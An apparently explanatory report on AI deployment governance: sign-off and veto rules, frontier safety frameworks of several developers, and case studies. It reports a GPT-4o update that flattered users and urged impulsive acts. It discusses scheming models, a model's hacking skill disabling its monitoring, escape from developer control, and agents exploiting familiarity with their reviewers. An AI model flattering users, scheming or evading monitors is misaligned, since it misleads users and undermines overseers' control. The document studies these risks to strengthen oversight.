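### Who signs and who can refuse

The retailer could have asked for several signatures, since each extra signatory may notice something the others missed. If two people each overlook a given fault 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will overlook it only 4% of the time. But if the second person signs because the first has signed, the figure remains 20%. Several signatures also make responsibility harder to assign, since each signatory can assume that another one read the logs. A single signature makes one person answerable, but the decision then depends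 heavily on that person's judgement. The retailer can get much of both advantages by collecting several independent ratings and one signature.

A second choice is whether the safety reviewer advises or has a veto. An adviser is easy to ignore when a launch date is close. A reviewer with a veto may refuse too often, because delays do the reviewer little harm. The executive may also stop thinking about safety if somebody else seems to have dealt with it. A sensible division gives the reviewer a veto over whether a candidate met the gate, which is mostly a question of fact, and an advisory role on everything else. A waiver of the gate would then need its own procedure.

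The retailer gives the signature to an executive who is senior to both the business owner and the safety reviewer and who should have no stake in the launch date. The World Economic Forum instead asks both sides to approve. The business owner is a natural signatory because they know the work and can change how it is done, but at the retailer that person is the head of customer service, who also gains most from an early start. If the safety reviewer signs, the business owner may treat safety as the reviewer's problem, and the reviewer will later have to judge a deployment they approved themselves.

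### How much review is enough

A full review would be wasteful for an agent that drafts internal emails. The depth can depend on how easily the company can undo a mistake and how many people it would reach. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, use a similar pair of measures, reversibility and impact, to sort individual actions while an agent is working. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person. Applied to whole deployments, the idea might look like this:

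| | Reaches few people | Reaches many people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Drafting replies for ten clerks: a short test and the team leader's signature | Suggesting products to all shoppers: a safety reviewer and a gradual release |
| Hard to undo | Closing the accounts of suspected fraudsters: a full review | Paying refunds to all customers: a full review, a retest and an executive's signature |

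A design change can move an agent from one of these categories to another. Refunds are hard to recover once paid, but a 24-hour wait before payment gives the retailer time to cancel a wrong one. The team that wants the agent should not choose the agent's category, because the team could describe the agent as harmless or split a large deployment into several small ones.

Some agents begin as an employee's own experiment and then spread. According to the World Economic Forum, such an agent should enter the formal process once it connects to company systems, works across several teams or takes consequential actions. A light review for small cases gives teams less reason to avoid the process.

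### When human review works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and found evidence that people are generally poor at overseeing algorithms. Many rules nevertheless rely on a human reviewer to catch a machine's mistakes. Such a rule can do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and the supplier blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to a summary by the Ford School (2025).

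Green's evidence is about people who check individual decisions, such as a clerk who approves each refund above $100, and does not directly cover a reviewer who spends days on one deployment. Green also proposes something close to a deployment review. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

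The retailer can adopt the requirement for evidence. Under its record, large refunds go to clerks, so it should test whether the clerks catch B's errors. It could mix 50 refunds it knows to be wrong with those B recommends, and count how many the clerks reject. If they reject only 20, the retailer should not treat them as a strong safeguard. The World Economic Forum recommends rotating approvers and regularly testing them on cases with known answers.

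Surgical checklists provide evidence on whether a short check helps before a step that is hard to reverse. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported on a 19-item checklist used in eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff paused before and after operations to confirm basic facts, such as the patient's identity. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared the same hospitals before and after adoption, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

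Urbach and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2014 across 101 Ontario hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The results are compatible with a modest benefit, but not with deaths falling by nearly half.

The 2009 study may have overstated the effect, or Ontario's surgical teams may have completed the form without doing the checks. The province required hospitals to report how often they used the checklist, and the hospitals reported very high rates. Lucian Leape, a physician who studied medical errors, argued in a commentary on the Ontario study that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. The hospitals in the 2009 study had local teams to introduce it and train staff. Under either explanation, a completed form is poor evidence that the team did the checks.

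### Signs that a review is a formality

A real review can change the outcome. The retailer's review restricted the order look-up and added the payment limit. A company can check whether its own reviews change outcomes by looking through past ones for refusals, new conditions and files sent back for more testing.

A short record without refusals is weak evidence that a committee rarely refuses. If it approved ten files in a row, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gave the upper bound for agent C. After 100 approvals in a row, the rate is probably below 3%. Such a low rate could be acceptable if teams withdraw weak proposals before the review. If they don't, and many approved agents later fail, the committee is approving agents that it should refuse.

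Review time is another sign of how carefully a committee checks its files. A committee that approves 30 files in an hour spends two minutes on each, which isn't enough to read the logs of B's 12 severe violations in the two tests, let alone question the evaluator about them. Reviewers may read the files beforehand, so the company should count that time too. It could also submit a test file with a serious, deliberate fault and see whether the committee notices.

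The simplest test is to ask the person who signed to name the main risk without looking at the file. An executive who had approved the first version of B and answered "wrong refunds" would have missed the more expensive risk, the disclosure of customer data.

### Assessing the decision-maker's understanding

Barrett and colleagues developed this last test much further in August 2026. They propose that a company assess whether the decision-maker understands the safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and treat the result as part of the safety decision. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but time pressure and AI-written documents have weakened that connection.

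The decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system in the setting where it will be used, and the decision itself, including what happens if it is wrong. They also have to understand why the company is making this decision rather than a different one. For example, an executive might understand agent B thoroughly but never have asked whether a clearer returns page would halve the number of refund requests.

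For each of these subjects, the decision-maker demonstrates five abilities. Barrett and colleagues designed tests for them around an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people and which wants an AI agent to write their software:

| Ability | Example of a test at RobotCorp |
|---|---|
| Reason | Reconstruct, with the safety case closed, how bad code could injure someone |
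| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions |
| Predict | Say which claims would weaken if the company halved its capacity to supervise the agent |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis |
| Revise | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

Nobody can master every detail, so the decision-maker may rely on experts but has to give reasons for trusting them. A register lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, RobotCorp's decision-maker does not need to know the model's internal architecture. If the decision depends on something the decision-maker does not understand, they must learn it, justify relying on somebody else, or not decide.

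A team of four worked through the RobotCorp case for 12 weeks, playing both the experts and the decision-makers. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The team hoped to rely on Google DeepMind's safety case, an argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly working against the people it serves. But the safety case depended on Google's internal oversight, which customers do not receive with the model. The team also took the safety case's threshold for severe harm to be more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Reviewers had also found unresolved objections to the argument.

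The team narrowed the plan from general use to use by the product developers, then designed controls that did not depend on a human reviewer outsmarting the agent. Every code change would go through checks on systems that the agent could not reach, and physical safeguards on the robots would limit the damage from any bad code that got through. Since RobotCorp had no evidence yet that these controls would work, the decision became whether to keep investing in them, with deployment left to a later review.

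The exercise shows that looking for gaps in understanding can change a plan before anybody signs it. Writing down their own gaps also made team members admit that they did not fully understand a case they had helped to build. However, the team never ran the tests, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish understanding from rehearsed answers. One participant claimed to understand the safety argument well enough to decide on further investment, yet listed three unresolved gaps that the decision depended on. The participant should have resolved these first under the method's rules.

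Barrett and colleagues also leave open how to handle chains of reliance in large companies, where a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Nor does the method address incentives. RobotCorp's decision-maker, the head of product development, wants faster development and could accept too much risk even while understanding it perfectly.

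The retailer could use a small version that takes an hour. The executive explains B's main risks without notes, predicts what would happen if attempted fraud doubled, and looks for one planted error in a summary of the results. If the executive fails, the reviewers explain the file again before anyone signs.

### What the signature binds

The executive has approved one configuration of B for a limited use and a limited time. Even within those limits, the retailer should begin slowly. It could send B 1,000 live requests, then 10,000, and continue to 50,000 only if the results remain good. The World Economic Forum advises organisations to start with narrow permissions and expand them only with new evidence and new approval. It also expects organisations to have practised pausing the agent and revoking its access before release.

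During the first stage, staff decide all 1,000 requests themselves without seeing B's answers, so that they cannot just agree with it. The retailer then compares the two sets of decisions before the 24-hour wait ends. It has decided in advance to withdraw B if it discloses any customer's data, or if it commits eight or more severe violations among the 1,000 requests.

B will reach eight violations about 1% of the time if its true violation rate is 0.3%, as in the tests, and about 78% of the time if the rate is 1%. Live requests contain less fraud than the tests did, so B's rate should be below 0.3%, and even four or five violations would be a reason to investigate.

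Stopping B does not undo its earlier decisions. The RobotCorp team faced the same problem with code in robots the company had already sold. It planned to trace everything the agent had written since the last clean check, remove it from software still in development, and audit the products already in use. If the retailer withdraws B, it should recheck B's refunds since the last clean audit and contact any customers who lost money.

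A change to the model, the tools or the permissions ends the approval. RobotCorp has a useful rule for such changes, which lets an updated agent keep proposing code but not add any to the product until the agent passes the tests again. Similarly, B could go back to drafting decisions for clerks while the evaluator repeats the 3,000 runs. At B's speed and price, the runs would cost about $1,650 and take up to 50 hours, plus grading. The executive then signs a new record, which can be brief if the results have hardly changed.

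The rule works only if the retailer knows about the change. Its contract should require the supplier to keep the model version fixed and announce any update. The retailer can also send B the same small set of test requests every day and look for a sudden difference in its answers.

The approval needs an expiry date even if nobody changes anything. A member of the RobotCorp team worried that a coding agent could become more capable as it gathered context and became familiar with the code and its reviewers, without any change that would trigger a new test. A refund agent that keeps notes on earlier cases could change similarly, and fraudsters will learn how it behaves. B therefore loses its access to the payment system on 20 July unless the executive has signed again. If the retailer retires B, the engineers also delete its credentials and the head of customer service assigns its unfinished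 requests to clerks.

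## Who can refuse a release at the AI developers

The retailer's safety reviewer can veto a candidate that fails the gate, but one executive decides everything else. The large AI developers have to divide the same powers, and their models could do far more damage than a refund agent. In general, their safety staff advise the executives, who make the decision.

AI developers describe these arrangements in documents called frontier safety frameworks. A framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to set such thresholds, and twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

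The rules matter most when safety staff advise against a launch that the business wants. Deploying anyway is an override, as is deploying a model that failed a safety gate. A useful framework makes clear who can order an override, who can undo it and who will hear about it.

### The rules side by side

The table covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

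| Company and version | Who evaluates and recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff test, with outsiders where the company sees a need; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | The chief executive or a delegate | The board | Test results and reasons for release; also the safeguards, if the model is above a High threshold |
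| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced in February 2026) | Staff test; experts inside and outside comment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate veto, but the board and a trust learn of the decision before release | Summaries of its reports on abilities and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff test and write a safety case | A company governance body | Unclear | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
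| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff test, with outside experts in some cases | Executive officers or their delegates | Unclear | Information about models' abilities and limits |
| Meta, February 2025 | Staff and outside experts assess the risk | Senior decision-makers | Unclear | Model cards and research papers |

Companies revise these documents often, so the Microsoft and Meta versions in the table may no longer be current. For Google DeepMind, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still used the September 2025 version in July 2026.

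"Unclear" means that outsiders cannot tell who would intervene, although a board can normally overrule its executives whether or not a framework mentions it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this to be a common weakness. Most of the companies it studied use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

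### How a decision is made at OpenAI

Of the five developers, OpenAI has the most explicit rules about who makes the final decision. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target reaches High. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help reaches Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

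The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that sent one retailer's refunds to the wrong customers would not trigger it, however often this happened.

The procedure starts with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for deeper testing, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. The group considers the test scores but is not bound by them, whereas the retailer's reviewers have no such discretion.

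If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It describes how severe harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

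Under Appendix B of the framework, the group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. They also appoint the group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and choose the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot stop a launch by failing to reach a conclusion.

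This arrangement has reasonable arguments in its favor. A committee that could block a launch by delaying would have a veto it didn't have to defend, and a single decision-maker, like the retailer's signatory, is easier to hold responsible. But the retailer's signatory should have no stake in the launch date, and a chief executive can hardly avoid having one. A committee member who wants another term also has some reason not to oppose the person who grants it.

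The board is the only check above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. To use this power well, the board has to learn about a disagreement in time. Appendix B gives the committee "visibility into processes", but it does not require Leadership to report a rejected recommendation or to wait between deciding and releasing. After a release, the board could still withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's computers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people had already downloaded.

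Outsiders might never hear about an override. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact that reasoning and does not have to include the group's recommendation. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the policy. Outside assessors may eventually reveal more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four organisations will have "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems.

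The chief executive also controls changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same procedure as a release. The chief executive could therefore change an inconvenient rule instead of overriding it, subject only to the board.

### Whether OpenAI's rules have changed since

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves these powers unchanged. Published in May 2026, it explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It uses a much lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that justification fail. For Europe, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. The document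 refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who approves a deployment. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

A larger change seemed likely in August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, unsuited to the systems it was now building. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

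OpenAI does not appear to have published that version by 4 December 2026, more than three months after announcing it in August. OpenAI (2025) announced the previous revision in February 2025 and published it in April. Meanwhile, the company has kept using the old levels. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI applied the Critical rating to a new model on 5 November.

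The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. For cybersecurity, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating and described the required safeguards in the same post, on 1 September. This may satisfy the wording, but a company that already has the model when it specifies the safeguards can fit them to that model, just as a retailer that sets its pass mark after the tests can fit it to the results.

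Some new practices have appeared outside the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on trial and error. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

In November, OpenAI described three stages: research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and release to customers. A model now needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The 2025 framework already required some safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability, but its main checkpoint for High models was external deployment. A review before employees get the model makes refusal easier, because nobody has yet announced a launch date or promised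 the model to a customer.

The November account is less definite about who conducts the review. It says determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under Appendix B, the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. The weaker wording probably does not replace that rule, since the post summarises current practice and is not an amendment. But until the new framework is published, outsiders cannot tell whether a model can pass from research to internal use without the group reviewing it.

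OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model after a stage has begun. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a "control room" can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the computers that run the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own off switch.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group depends on other people's evidence, and in August a dispute began over who was producing it. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the report said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity.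 OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they differ on whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now saw all the risks. This could matter when risks combine, for instance if a model's skill at hacking would let it disable the monitoring that guards against its other abilities. OpenAI replies that one executive does see them all. That may be enough, but an executive who manages several research groups has less time to look for such combinations than a team with no other job.

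The reorganisation does not change the formal powers in Appendix B, because the Preparedness team never had the authority to refuse a release. It could still affect how good the group's information is.

### Anthropic's policy and the pledge to pause

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. If they chose to proceed, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

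The trust is a group of people without a financial stake in Anthropic who can elect a majority of its directors. It could not veto a particular release, but it could object and, over time, choose directors who took safety more seriously. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Compared with OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's gave the board a clearer right to know before a release, but no explicit procedure for reversing one.

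The best-known part of the policy was Anthropic's promise, in place since 2023, to pause training or deployment of a model if the company lacked the safeguards that the model's abilities required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

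The May 2025 version of the promise also had an exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Since February, the lack of a clear lead has been enough to release Anthropic from the pause, without its having to point to a particular rival's conduct.

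Anthropic's reason is that safety is "a collective action problem". The risk of catastrophe depends on several developers, so if one company stops, it may only give the lead to less careful ones. A promise that a company cannot keep also has little value, and withdrawing it openly may be more honest than reinterpreting it under pressure.

A pledge of this kind may never apply. If three developers are within a few months of one another, none has a significant lead, and all three can continue even if each believes its safeguards are inadequate. The company also judges its own lead. Anterola and colleagues identify a further loss in version 3.0, which dropped advanced cyberattacks as a category. The previous version had listed them as a possible danger but postponed choosing a threshold. Anthropic still tests for cyber ability, but the policy no longer commits it to a response.

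Companies can pause without a pledge. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A voluntary pause has the same immediate effect as a required one, but outsiders cannot predict it and have no grounds to complain if it does not happen.

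### Lowering safeguards because of a rival

OpenAI has a similar exception with more conditions. It applies if another company releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, provided that:

- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
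- its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's, and it shares information to support this claim

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one of the four factors it considers is the existing risk from other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore also make a deployment look more acceptable when OpenAI hasn't invoked the exception. OpenAI is required to make a public acknowledgement only when it invokes the exception.

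A hypothetical example illustrates the argument for such clauses. Suppose 1,000 criminals a year want a model's help with an attack, and an unguarded model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 3%. A rival already offers an unguarded model, and 900 of them use it. They carry out 27 successful attacks, and the other 100 carry out one without help. If a cautious developer removes its own safeguards and those 100 use its model, they succeed three times instead of once, and the total rises from 28 to 30. Most of the harm came from the rival's model, and the cautious developer's safeguards were preventing only two attacks a year, perhaps while frustrating thousands of legitimate users.

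The same example also shows what is wrong with the argument. Two attacks matter even if they are a small part of 30, and the word "meaningfully" leaves the company to decide whether they count. Small increases also accumulate. Five exceptions that each raise the overall risk by 5% together raise it by 28%, although each might look negligible when a company approves it.

Under the condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, the least careful rival determines how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%, this condition would allow OpenAI to fall to 51%. If a new company blocked only 20%, OpenAI could go lower still. The requirement not to increase the overall risk is supposed to prevent this, so the protection depends on how strictly OpenAI applies that requirement.

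Developers already borrow from each other's frameworks, and exceptions can spread in the same way. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports resemble Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which abilities to track. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure their risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards collectively. Each company could justify lowering its standards by pointing to another that had already done so.

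The argument from rivals is also much stronger for misuse than for accidents. A criminal whom one company refuses can go to a laxer one, which makes the first company's refusal less useful. But if a model escapes its developer's control, a rival's carelessness does not make that escape any less harmful. Two developers that each run a 1% risk of such an accident create a combined risk of about 2%, so a lone company that stops reduces the world's risk unless its stopping causes others to take more risks.

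Companies also have difficulty confirming what a rival has done, because they mostly test for dangerous abilities with private methods and few outsiders can inspect their safeguards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its 2026 training pause as a costly choice made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies continue developing models without putting the more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

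Shared standards would remove much of the case for exceptions based on what rivals do, since keeping safeguards would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. Until such standards exist, an exception with public conditions is better than an unwritten one. Developers could make these exceptions safer by requiring the board to approve each use, setting an expiry date, and measuring any increase in risk from the original level instead of the level set by the previous exception.

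### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an independent comparison by the testing organisation METR, lists the elements that the companies' policies share. According to a summary by Anterola and colleagues, nine of the 12 policies in the 2025 edition contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. All 12 had some mechanism for accountability.

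Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, assessed how substantial such elements were. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and reasons, and suggested an improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

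They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it. Companies also have the fewest technical excuses here, because other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, while nobody yet knows how to measure every danger of a new model. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

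Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, a weakness closer to the retailer's problem. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. An executive has much more room to approve a launch when the rule requires an "acceptable" risk than when it requires an upper bound below 1%.

The scores have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The scores are based on what companies wrote rather than what the companies did, so a careful company that writes little down could score badly. They reflect whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and scoring required judgement. The criteria follow a model of risk management that some of the same people at SaferAI had proposed, so a company with a different but sound approach could also score badly.

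The ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic received its 34% in December 2025 and replaced the rated policy two months later. Stelling and colleagues had already found cases where companies weakened commitments without a clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a record of each change and the reasons for it, as the retailer does with dated amendments. OpenAI promises to publish such a record within 30 days for material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework.

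### The same ability under different thresholds

Even a strong right to refuse is useful only if a dangerous result reaches the person who holds it. This depends on the threshold, and Anterola and colleagues found that three leading developers had very different ones for cybersecurity:

| Company | Cyber threshold | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | What the model can do |
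| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets, without human help | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The harm that would follow |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | None | Nothing |

Suppose each of the three companies built a model that could find and exploit software flaws automatically. OpenAI would rate the model High and need safeguards before deploying it. Google DeepMind might conclude that defenders would repair most of the flaws first, keeping the expected harm below its threshold. Anthropic could add the same safeguards as OpenAI, but version 3.0 of its framework would not require them. A customer who read that each company had complied with its own framework would learn little about which model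 was safer.

Anterola and colleagues propose to translate such thresholds into a common unit, the expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The extra harm from a model is the difference between this total with the model and without it. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $500 million. If a publicly available model doubles the success rate, the total becomes $1 billion, so the model adds $500 million. The method then adjusts for how the company releases the model. If restricting access to vetted customers cut the exposure to a tenth, the extra harm would be $50 million. If publishing the weights doubled the exposure, the extra harm would be $1 billion. The same model could exceed a common limit under one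 release plan but not another.

An attack has several stages, and all of them have to work for it to succeed. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of four stages, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 24% if the chance at each stage is 70%. A moderate improvement in each skill can therefore greatly increase harm, which a company might miss if it tested the skills separately.

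A common unit would let an auditor compare companies, but the numbers are still weak. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their values for attack volumes, success rates and the effects of restricted access are illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose a limit for biological weapons, but for automated AI research they defined one, based on the speed of AI progress, that covered the wording of all three companies.

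According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared capability limits in late 2026 that would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A company whose model was about to pass a limit would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

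## What happened when safety evidence met a launch plan

The frameworks set out who may refuse a release. Outsiders can see how a company uses that power only when a warning conflicts with a planned launch and somebody reveals what happened. The public knows of four such decisions in some detail. OpenAI made three, and Microsoft made the fourth, about a search engine that used an OpenAI model.

### The GPT-4o update

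OpenAI often updates the models behind ChatGPT without giving them a new name. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the launch. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length before launch, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk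 of sycophancy for a while, but the deployment process included no test for it.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests count the same ratings. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, even if its answers have become worse for users. The expert testers judged the model differently, which is a good reason to take their doubts seriously.

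OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also tested for deception and hallucination (presenting false statements as fact), but used those results mainly to track progress. It had set no standard that the experts' impressions had to meet, so it had to decide how much weight to give their doubts when it already had favourable numbers. It launched the update because users had liked it.

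The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its expert testers. That is a fair description, although the launch was not clearly an override as defined here, because the update had not failed a safety gate and OpenAI does not report that any tester advised against releasing it. Vague doubts are also hard to act on. If testers feel that something is slightly off about half of all updates, blocking all of those updates would hold back many harmless ones. OpenAI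 does not say how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

The company then announced several changes to its approval process:

- It would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block it.
- It would block a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good.
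- It would add tests for sycophancy and give expert testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model first.
- It would announce small updates too, and describe their known limitations.

The second change is the most important, because it gives testers' doubts a formal role. It still leaves a lot to judgement, since OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt must be or who decides whether it is strong enough. The account uses "we" for every decision, so readers cannot tell who approved the update. It also omits how many testers had doubts and how many users took part in the A/B test.

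### GPT-6 Astra

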